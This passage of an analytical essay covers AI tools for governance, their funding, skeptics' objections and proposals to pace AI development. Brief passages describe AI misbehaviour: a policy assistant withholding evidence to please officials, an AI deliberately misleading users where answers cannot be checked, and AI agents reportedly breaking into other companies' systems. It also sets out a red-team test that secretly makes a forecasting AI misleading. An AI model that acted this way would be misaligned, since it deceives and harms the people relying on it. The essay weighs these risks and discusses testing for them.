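Forecasts and fact-checks mostly speed up analysis, which took only 6 of the 24 months in the earlier example of a safety rule. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes a design meant to shorten the other 18 months. In this design, an AI delegate represents each party and a neutral AI mediator looks for a deal.

Each delegate reads background documents, asks its client about priorities and works out a strategy. The mediator can hear confidential information from both sides without passing it on. It proposes deals to the delegates, which take a proposal back to their clients and explain why it would be hard to get more.

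Suppose an agency and an AI company are negotiating how long the government may review a new model. The agency needs at least 30 days, and the company can accept at most 60. If both tell the mediator the truth and it splits the difference, they get 45 days. But if the company pretends its limit is 40, the mediator proposes 35. If the agency also exaggerates and says it needs 50, the mediator finds no possible deal, even though both sides would have accepted anything from 30 to 60 days.

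Confidentiality doesn't remove this temptation to lie. Forethought points out that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can eliminate it without giving up many good deals. A good design can only make lying less useful or make it harder to tell when lying would help.

Forethought's designers also consider today's AI too insecure for high-stakes negotiations. An AI delegate might please its client in the short term instead of protecting the client's interests, and an opponent who hacked the AI mediator would learn everyone's negotiating limits. They suggest starting with low-stakes decisions, such as the temperature of an office.

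The same collection describes a tool for groups of 3 to 300 people that would interview each member privately, map where they agree and keep revising a proposal until most could accept it. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it would do background research, which might prevent a group from agreeing on something false. Another design would use AI to settle contract disputes. Researchers could pilot it alongside ordinary arbitration, without affecting real cases, and compare the AI's decisions with the arbitrators'. Regulators could test AI advice in the same way.

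These tools could also help people coordinate against everyone else. Forethought mentions price-fixing, collusion among AI companies and coup plots, and confidentiality would make all three easier. Forethought still expects some versions of the tools to do more good than harm, but it isn't sure which ones.

### An institution for AI advice

Finnveden's *Project ideas* suggests that a government could set up a nonpartisan agency that uses the best available AI to answer policy questions. The model is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in the 1970s so that it would depend less on the president's budget office. An AI advice agency would reduce the government's dependence on AI companies, and on any AI that the president's staff set up to favor their own side.

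Finnveden thinks politicians may find it easier to agree on such an agency before they know what its AI will conclude. For example, supporters and opponents of mandatory testing might both now expect a fair analysis to favor them. If an AI had already estimated that testing would prevent few disasters, supporters would have a reason to object to the agency. He therefore wants institutions to start building a track record early.

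Finnveden cites a survey of economists about the Congressional Budget Office as evidence that such an agency can earn trust. More than 30 agreed, and none disagreed, that its forecasts of the effects of both parties' bills had been credible, allowing for the assumptions the law requires it to make. But much of the office's work concerns spending and revenue, which the government later measures. An agency that estimated how much a testing law reduces the chance of disaster would have few results to build a reputation on.

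A more modest alternative would be a body that checks whether the AI the government uses is honest and politically neutral, but doesn't give advice. In a later essay, Finnveden worried that working with governments would be slow and guessed that developers should improve their tools elsewhere first. He held this view weakly and said he would welcome an attempt by people who knew government better.

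This caution has a drawback. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organizations to be the main early users of forecasting and scenario tools. Even if a tool would help the whole organization, someone inside has to risk their reputation to get it adopted. Developers who never work with officials won't learn who those people are or what would persuade them.

### When AI can build the tools itself

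All these designs need developers, but AI may soon do much of the development. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published 13 months after the original proposal, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden write that the quality of AI models was the main obstacle to useful tools two years earlier. By April 2026, they were fairly confident that existing models could run several highly useful tools, but nobody had done the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, they expect computing power, deserved trust and ways to tell whether a tool is right to become scarce instead.

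If computing power is scarce, whoever can pay for it will have the best tools. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want to persuade AI companies, governments and large charities that such tools are worth a serious budget. In his earlier essay, Finnveden suggested starting forecasting projects inside AI companies, partly because outside projects may no longer compete if companies keep their best models to themselves. He also wanted companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that each could check the others. A tool that only the AI companies had would improve their decisions but could leave their regulators further behind.

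Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or biased tool wins users early and keeps them by recommending itself and criticizing its rivals. To prevent this, they would fund tools that outsiders can audit, and organizations whose income doesn't depend on engagement or political influence. These organizations often can't afford to build the best tools, but they could test other people's. One test, from Forethought's fact-checking sketches, is to ask a model the same question twice with the names of the companies or political parties swapped. If the answer changes, the model is probably biased.

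Getting good tools into use early can also help, because whichever tool comes first will have an advantage. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn that people who worry about trust lock-in might avoid launching anything and leave that advantage to developers who worry less.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden find the shortage of ground truth the hardest to address. In *epistemic misalignment*, a trusted reasoning tool steers its users away from the truth without their noticing. For example, if officials rate a policy assistant highly when a problem seems settled, it might learn to leave out evidence that would reopen the question. They want research into how current tools fail and what reliability would mean where nobody can check the answers, but they say they have no clear picture of the solution.

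Their priorities therefore differ from tool to tool:

| Tool | Main worry | What they would fund or do now |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Too little data for testing methods | Models that have seen nothing after a fixed date |
| Tracking misinformation | Trust in the wrong tool | Open, auditable systems and early adoption |
| Conceptual research | Answers that satisfy people but are wrong | Research on training methods, with caution about adoption |

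Finnveden proposed a test for whether such work will last. A project should not duplicate what more computing power will achieve anyway, or what companies already have strong reasons to do. Systems that write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions pass this test because they turn computing power into training data. Research on how to train a model on documents in the order people wrote them also passes. Developers could then use each new year of text to test what the model had learned from earlier years, but they have to choose this order before an expensive training run begins.

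If Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are right, funders should spend less on features that AI will soon be able to write and more on things that take human time, such as expert judgments and relationships with ministries. But waiting for tools to become cheap would be risky. Automated AI research would lower their cost by speeding up AI progress, so they would become affordable just when the need for governance was growing fastest.

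### Where the money has gone

The largest call for proposals for these tools seems to have come from Coefficient Giving, a major American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In its *Request for Proposals*, the funder planned to give about $8 million to $10 million in grants for AI that supports forecasting and sound reasoning. Projects would typically receive $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. Applications closed on February 6, 2026.

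The call was for forecasts that were useful as well as accurate, with preference given to questions that would help someone make a decision, such as how a particular carbon tax would affect emissions. It also covered tools that break vague policy questions into measurable parts, fact-checkers, argument analyzers, and "arbitrators" that read a dispute and suggest bets the two sides could make about it.

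Coefficient Giving reasoned that AI companies would fix obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because customers dislike them, but would have less reason to fix subtle biases. Mild flattery, for example, can make users happier while making their reasoning worse. This is a good argument for charitable funding, because the market may not correct these biases.

But the funder was more confident about its plans for forecasting and expected to support more projects there. It thought AI might match superforecasters before 2030. AI roughly did so in 2026, with startups among the leaders. This suggests that the market was already producing accurate AI forecasters, and that a grant would probably have done more for tools that connect forecasts with decisions.

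On February 25, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. The fund, which had reportedly given out $15.9 million in 2025, became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March, another of its calls, which covered courses, fellowships and events, still listed AI for epistemics and forecasting, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research center at the University of Washington.

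No list of awards under the call is easy to find, so it is unclear how much of the planned $8 million to $10 million applicants received. Some earlier grants are public. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records $532,400 for tournaments comparing language models with people, which probably helped fund the bot-versus-Pro results described earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* records $610,000 to improve AI forecasting and apply it to AI governance. According to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, the startup FutureSearch received $356,000 in May 2025 to automate the writing of forecasting questions and make the results free to the public. These three grants total about $1.5 million.

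Other programs mostly make smaller grants. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invited work on automating research and forecasting, and the institute's past grants include an open-source forecasting assistant and a test of whether debate between AI agents improves forecasts. In 2025, Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid researchers and developers to spend 12 weeks on pilot projects. The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, started a program for AI that promotes truth-seeking and received hundreds of applications. EA Funds, which pools donations, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that supports forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance.

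| Funder | Sum | What is known of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 call | $8–10 million planned | Expected to fund fewer projects than announced |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year; $10,000 to over $300,000 per grant | A forecasting assistant, among other projects |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | Several projects are continuing, some with its support, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter |
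| Cosmos Institute and partner | $1 million; $1,000–10,000 per grant in the first round | The first recipients had 90 days to build a prototype |
| EA Funds, new fund | About $1 million to start; usually under $150,000 per grant | First report due by the end of the year |

Adding these sums up would be misleading. EA Funds will spend most of its money on other work, and forecasting may get only a small part of Foresight's total. fundsforNGOs describes a 2026 Foresight program with about $3 million a year for subjects that include neurotechnology and longevity. Even the amount in Coefficient Giving's original plan was only about a tenth of the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

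These programs have supported forecasting far more visibly than negotiation, probably partly because forecasting tools are easier to check, even though negotiation takes up more of the time spent making a rule. A forecasting developer can show funders a Brier score, while the developer of a negotiation tool may have only a few satisfied users to show them. Funders who want evidence before they pay will tend to favor the same checkable work that AI companies do, unless they also fund ways to test tools that are harder to evaluate.

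Money may not stay scarce. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. EA Funds thinks organizations able to use the money will be harder to find, and argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. If so, the small grants in the table could matter more than their size suggests, because even a charity with a billion dollars for negotiation tools would need people who had already tried to build them.

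Governments could also fund these tools, and they have funded similar work before. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 in which researchers first identified superforecasters. A government that funded AI negotiation or advice tools would have an advantage over any charity because it could test them on its own decisions.

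## Why do skeptics doubt that such funding can close the gap?

A government could learn whether AI advice was good by testing it on its own decisions, but many skeptics doubt that it would then follow good advice. Others think that donors have already tried something similar with little success, that companies will build the tools without the funding, or that the tools will mostly help the wrong people. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI development, which would be another way to address the gap.

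### Would leaders listen?

In his essay on AI superforecasters for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander hopes that politicians with AI forecasts will make better policy but doesn't expect much. Governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees little reason why adding an AI expert would change that. He also sees technically skilled people post false claims that a chatbot could quickly correct, sometimes a chatbot they are helping to build.

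He noticed the same reluctance in himself. His own movement had already spent its money and energy pursuing an American-Chinese treaty to slow AI when two AI systems put the chance of one at about 1% and 2%. He stayed hopeful, and admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview. He may have been right to reject them, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters have. But a minister who dislikes a forecast can usually find an equally good reason to reject it.

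In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden puts more weight on ignorance. He thinks most of the risk that AI takes over, or that humanity dies out, comes from "unforced errors", which people would avoid if they understood the danger. Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many underestimate the chance that it will. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about it, he would cut his estimate of the risk by more than half. He grants that political and selfish motives distort beliefs, but he thinks people often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough.

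Who is right depends partly on how large the danger is. In a hypothetical example, two AI laboratories each decide whether to race or slow down. If both make the same choice, they split a market worth 100. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each laboratory that races also increases the chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 200.

| Chance of disaster added by each racing laboratory | Both slow down | Both race | Only one races | Best choice for each |
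|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 each | 46 each | 78 for the racer, 18 for the other | Race |
| 5% | 50 each | 30 each | 70 for the racer, 10 for the other | Race |
| 20% | 50 each | −30 each | 40 for the racer, −20 for the other | Slow down |

Suppose both laboratories believe the chance is 1%. If it is really 20%, a forecast they trusted would make them slow down, so they were racing only because they underestimated the chance. If it is really 5%, they would keep racing even with a forecast they trusted, because each would still gain by racing whatever the other did, although both would be better off if neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real laboratories.

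So the objection is strong against forecasts alone and weaker against tools that help rivals reach and verify an agreement. Forecasts might also become more persuasive over time. Alexander suggests that experts lost the public's trust through a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and that a run of good calls by AI could slowly restore the habit of listening. But he expects this to take many years, and if AI improves as quickly as people worried about the gap assume, some of the most important decisions will be made before then.

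### What did past spending achieve?

Donors have paid for better forecasts for years, so their record is some guide to what more money would do. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) estimates that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, have given close to $100 million. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

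He knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. Donors to the movement's other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that passed or nearly did. He also argues that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms, tournaments and software. He thinks this is because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

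The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in a comment, after declaring an interest, that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to build more capable systems, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at British and American agencies, but couldn't publish most of the details. In one public example, forecasters in an institute tournament predicted that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, which contributed to Coefficient Giving's decision to fund better ones. The chief executive also conceded that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress, that forecasts of policies' effects still did not meet officials' needs well, and that it was uncertain whether the research would prove valuable enough.

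An outside donor can't give much weight to successes that nobody is allowed to describe. But any research institute would struggle to meet Abramovitch's standard, because an institute's effects are spread thinly over many decisions. The chief executive considers think tanks a fairer comparison, and argues that a small fraction of the billions going into AI policy is worth spending on clearer beliefs. If forecasts guided $5 billion of spending and made it 2% more effective, the gain would be worth $100 million. However, there is no public evidence that they have guided anything like that much.

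A staff member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, corrected Abramovitch, saying that the center had not received millions in grants and that most of its income came from organizations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. The center was also advising a British minister's team, which is modest evidence that some officials want such help. But the staff member agreed that donors had spent too much on platforms and research, and said that donors had never funded the work of applying forecasts to decisions.

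Another commenter, a superforecaster who works for the charity Founders Pledge, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. When this person investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed described accurate forecasts as nearly a by-product. They said the main benefit came from having to ask precise questions, bring disagreements into the open and break an argument into steps. If they are right, an AI that returns a probability in five minutes could give an official an accurate forecast without the main benefit, unless its designers make the official do some of that work.

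Abramovitch has a good case against funding more forecasting platforms and more precise forecasts, but a weaker one against helping institutions use forecasts, because donors have hardly tried it. One economist who commented is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and funders could learn more from its results than from either side's list of examples.

Ozzie Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, in 2019 to build software for careful reasoning. Its tools include Guesstimate, which calculates with uncertain numbers, and Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. In 2026 Gooen put QURI into maintenance mode and took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, even though the software still works and some researchers still use it.

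QURI had trouble with money, computing power and staff. It raised money a year at a time, and much less than $1 million each time. Two larger funds interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, both closed fairly quickly. Gooen had considered starting a company, but he thought the market was small and wasn't sure that Squiggle was valuable enough, especially as language models changed what people needed from such tools. Lately he had felt short of money for computing in particular, a shortage that Forethought expects to become general. He eventually left for a job at an AI company.

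To make the next such group last, a donor would have to promise several years of funding and a computing budget. Maintaining finished software costs much less. QURI has enough money to maintain its main tools for at least four years.

### Will companies build the tools anyway?

Even $100 million is little by the industry's standards. According to Abramovitch, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions. Coefficient Giving planned a call for AI reasoning tools of up to $10 million, less than 1% of what either has raised. Alexander adds that the startups now selling AI forecasts have little protection from imitation. He sees no reason why ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't soon offer the same feature.

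Finnveden accepts much of this and tells funders to avoid building anything that others will build better. But he can imagine the leading companies working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions. He can also imagine them using their AI almost exclusively for technical research. He isn't sure that either outcome is inevitable, so he is trying to influence which one happens.

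Prediction markets are an example of what companies build without charitable funding. Investors paid for large platforms, where people now trade about $500 billion a year, by Abramovitch's figures. Much of the trading is on questions that attract customers and resolve quickly, such as a basketball player's statistics or whether the price of bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes.

Even important questions are unattractive to traders if they resolve slowly, because the money staked on them could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a share pays $1 if a certain treaty still exists in ten years, and a trader is certain it will. If the market pays no interest and a safe bond pays 4% a year, 68 cents in bonds would also grow to about $1. The trader should therefore refuse to pay more than 68 cents for the share, and the market could show a probability of 68% for something everybody knows will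 happen.

Coefficient Giving expects a similar bias in AI companies, with model improvements coming largely from work on tasks that are economically important and easy to measure. This is premise 1 applied to companies, and it is the best argument for charitable funding here. The argument doesn't apply to accurate short-range forecasters, because companies have already built those. It applies better to testing whether a policy assistant misleads its users, or to a negotiation tool for governments, which few people would buy.

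The earlier argument about timing remains, because getting a tool a few months sooner doesn't require outspending anyone and sometimes takes only a small push. In a draft of his essay, Alexander complained that politicians can't use ordinary conditional forecasts to learn what a choice would cause. After he sent the draft to the startup FutureSearch, it added causal forecasts. A skeptic could fairly answer that a company so responsive to one blogger didn't need a grant. But someone had to know what to request, and users with policy problems are rarer than users who want to know the price of oil.

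### Could the tools speed up AI itself?

Wei Dai raises an objection that would apply even if the funding worked perfectly. He attributes AI's weak strategic reasoning to its need for so many examples, and asks whether anyone could remove that need without making AI much more capable in general. If not, he asks how people who work on good reasoning can avoid succeeding before society is ready for the result.

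Developers can improve AI advice without teaching models to learn from fewer examples. They can collect more examples of good judgment, or build software that makes an existing model check its sources and argue against itself. Because these methods don't make models better at learning, they are less dangerous but also less powerful. Finnveden makes a similar distinction when he advises against working on training models on text written by other models. Such training could help with forecasting, since developers could keep recent events out of the text, but it would also be very useful for AI capabilities generally.

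A program that helped governments and laboratories equally could still increase the shortfall in governance capacity. In the earlier growth model, suppose funding raises the yearly growth of capacity from 20% to 30% and the yearly growth of need from 100% to 110%. After three years, governance would meet 12% of needs instead of 11%, but the shortfall would be 816 units instead of 714. Even a rise of two percentage points in the growth of need would cancel the reduction in the shortfall that the extra capacity would bring.

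When Coefficient Giving invited proposals, it said it had considered this risk seriously and thought the net effect was more likely to be positive. Its reasons were that the sums were modest, the projects concerned particular uses of AI rather than fundamental improvements to models, and the work should make models more transparent and truthful. It also tried to exclude projects that could help AI deceive people or act independently.

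That is a good answer for a $10 million program, but it weakens as the program grows, because its first reason is that the program is small. Proponents such as Finnveden want AI companies and governments to invest in these tools on a much larger scale, and a company that put thousands of AI researchers to work on better reasoning could not call its effort small. Dai's objection is therefore weak against most of the projects donors have funded so far, but much stronger against the most ambitious version of the remedy.

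### Who benefits first?

Veniamin Veselovsky of the forecasting startup Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News in October 2026 that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they move fast when they think they can make money. He also worried that Russia or China might have better systems. Another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government, but it also gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in that company's industry. The company may prepare for a rule, or lobby against it, before the regulator finishes writing it.

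Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how such an advantage could last. Whoever has the best tools can turn better information into money or political power, and use those to stay ahead. Forethought calls this "epistemic power concentration".

The richest and fastest users will benefit first from more accurate AI forecasts. This is a real drawback of the technology, but it isn't a good reason to withhold public money. Hedge funds will buy forecasts whether or not a charity pays for anything. A donor or government has more influence over whether regulators, legislators and opposition parties have tools of similar quality. The objection counts mainly against grants that make AI forecasts more accurate for everyone.

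Officials who get the tools may also trust ones that subtly mislead them. This epistemic misalignment is most likely where nobody can check the answers. Forethought distinguishes two ways the lack of ground truth could matter. It might prevent developers from making very good tools, leaving people with mediocre advice that they probably know is mediocre. Or developers might find a method that makes the tools much more powerful but aims them at something slightly different from the truth, and people could then base enormous decisions on false answers. An AI with aims of its own could deliberately mislead people whenever they couldn't check what it told them.

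Finnveden proposes a test in which people use an AI to forecast events up to a year away, while a separate team secretly does its best to make that AI subtly misleading. It would be reassuring if people noticed. If they ended up with terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them about the next decade, where outcomes would arrive too late to expose it. Researchers can run this test now because all its questions resolve within a year. Passing it would not prove that an honest developer's tool has no blind spots, since nobody would be looking for errors that the developer shares.

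A more ordinary danger is trust lock-in, where a poor tool stays popular because it came first. Alexander thinks prediction markets could help. If two AI systems disagree about a presidential candidate, people can see which one wins money from the other, or follow the market price and rely on neither. But a market can only help settle disagreements about questions that resolve fairly soon, as the ten-year treaty example shows.

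There is no objective check for the most disputed decisions made by a tool that labels claims as misinformation. Building such a tool has so far required editorial judgment, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. Forethought warns that automation will make computing power matter more, and anybody with money can buy computing power. It concludes that people who care about accuracy should start sooner. This seems right but insufficient, since every developer with an agenda will also believe their own tool is honest.

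The danger from misleading tools is the only objection that describes a problem more money could make worse. People will trust better-funded tools more, and funders have paid for far more work on building these tools than on finding out when they mislead.

### Slowing down the faster side

The gap would also narrow if AI developed more slowly. Deliberately slowing AI development, usually called *pacing*, could allow more time for other precautions. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* lists tighter security at biological laboratories and better alignment of AI with human wishes as examples.

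On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

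The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, and notes that the signers disagree with one another. They did not ask for a pause. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies take the worry seriously, and that people who know about a danger can still add to it.

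Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, went further in the autumn. As late as 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now calls current models a gold mine for that research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He also wanted more time for public deliberation.

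His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation with five parts. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* summarizes them:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
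- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would keep a new model from going straight on to build its own successor.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards were not good enough.

The wait addresses premise 3 because a fixed delay slows AI most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build each generation of models. A three-month wait would reduce its output from 2 generations a year to about 1.3. If AI then cut the building time to one month, the laboratory could produce 12 generations a year without the wait but only 3 with it. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

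Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. La Nación reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. It also postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety.

### Objections to pacing

In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow the AI frontier. He argued that the two companies are the frontier, so they can slow it without a new regulator or any change to antitrust law. He added that they already have reasons to be careful, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable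 models. He thinks that if they insist on their preferred rules first, people should conclude that they want to use regulation against competitors.

Anthropic's delay partly supports him, since the company didn't need anyone's permission. Axios reports that OpenAI also paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems. But these pauses were short, and a laboratory that slowed down alone for a year could lose its place to one that didn't. Amodei answers that nobody should rely completely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. His critics say the same of an industry that drafts its own legislation. Scientific American notes that skeptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

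Other opponents worry about China. Liccardo (2026) writes in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing down would ensure China writes the rules for the next century. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

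How long American laboratories could accept delays from regulation without losing their lead depends on the size of that lead. Suppose they are a year ahead, each generation of models takes six months, and a new rule adds three months to each American generation. If Chinese laboratories kept the old pace, they would catch up after four American generations, or three years.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same race. He calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small will probably require an agreement with China, because it will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would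 resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. The United States might manage mostly alone if a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but a domestic rule can't provide enough time if the research takes a decade. Nobody can currently measure how close researchers are to knowing how to make much more capable AI safe, so neither side can show its estimate is right.

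In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would have much effect. He points out that a company could write a risk report to satisfy the law without taking it seriously, and that the major laboratories already test their models. He also reports that evaluators inside the companies are not getting full access, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

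### Does pacing need the capacity that is missing?

Amodei thinks political institutions are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. His plan still relies on those institutions to pass a law, hire testers, set thresholds and order powerful companies to stop.

The signers of the July letter acknowledged that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same shortage when it reviewed the regulatory regime that OpenAI proposed in 2026. OpenAI had described the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Most of what the regime needed did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

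The proposals don't all need the same amount of capacity, however. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Measure | What a government has to do | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Find out when training ended and what the company uses the model for | Deciding which new models it covers |
| Evaluators inside companies | Recruit skilled people and guarantee their access | Trade secrets |
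| Risk reports | Have somebody competent audit them | Telling a sincere report from a legal exercise |
| Power to block a model | Test it and compare it with a threshold | Agreeing on which tests and thresholds are good enough |
| Agreement with China | Negotiate, then inspect data centers abroad | Getting rivals to allow inspection |

A waiting period is the easiest rule to enforce because it mostly requires checking dates. Enforcing it takes less understanding of AI than deciding whether a particular model is safe, much as residents didn't need to understand AI to block data centers. A three-month wait is long enough for a safety test, but too short for a legislature to respond to the results.

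Governments can also stop a model with very little preparation, but they may do it badly. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, over a security vulnerability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether this was wise, but it criticizes the government for having to improvise, using legal powers not designed for AI and without giving the company due process.

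Pacing AI therefore requires some of the missing governance capacity, but a simple version requires much less than keeping up with unrestricted AI would. The largest obstacle is passing the law, and here the argument is circular because the slow legislatures that are a reason for pacing would also have to adopt it. Perhaps for this reason, some legislators have turned to the companies. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state AI safety laws urged the leading laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

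### Do the two remedies compete?

In the growth model, the two remedies are more effective together. After three years, the share of needs met falls to 34% of its starting level if the growth of capacity is doubled, 51% if the growth of need is halved, and 81% if both are done.

Building AI tools for governance and campaigning for a slowdown compete for people and donations. The same few funders pay for both, and a talented researcher can't work full time on both negotiation software and lobbying for a treaty. A slowdown would also delay better models and the better advice they could provide. The delay probably matters little for now if existing models are already good enough for useful tools, as Forethought believes.

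The tools might also weaken support for pacing. If donors had trusted the forecasts Alexander received, they might have stopped working for a treaty and so made the forecasts come true. Forethought expects such self-fulfilling forecasts to become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal. A well-designed tool could reduce the danger by also estimating how much a campaign would raise the chance of success, since raising it from 1% to 3% might still be worth the money.

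Or the tools might strengthen that support. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests that AI that is good enough at strategy might conclude that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. This would require companies to act against their commercial interest by not training their models to abandon that conclusion.

A waiting period could serve both remedies. Anthropic's rule keeps a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, but the company could still use the model for safety work during that time. If a 90-day rule worked the same way and gave public agencies early access, officials would have three months with the best available AI before developers used it to build a better one. Officials could use it to look for weaknesses in power grids or to draft the next set of tests. Few agencies could do much with those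 three months today, because they would need secure software, trained staff and a list of problems ready on the first day. A funder could start paying for that preparation now.
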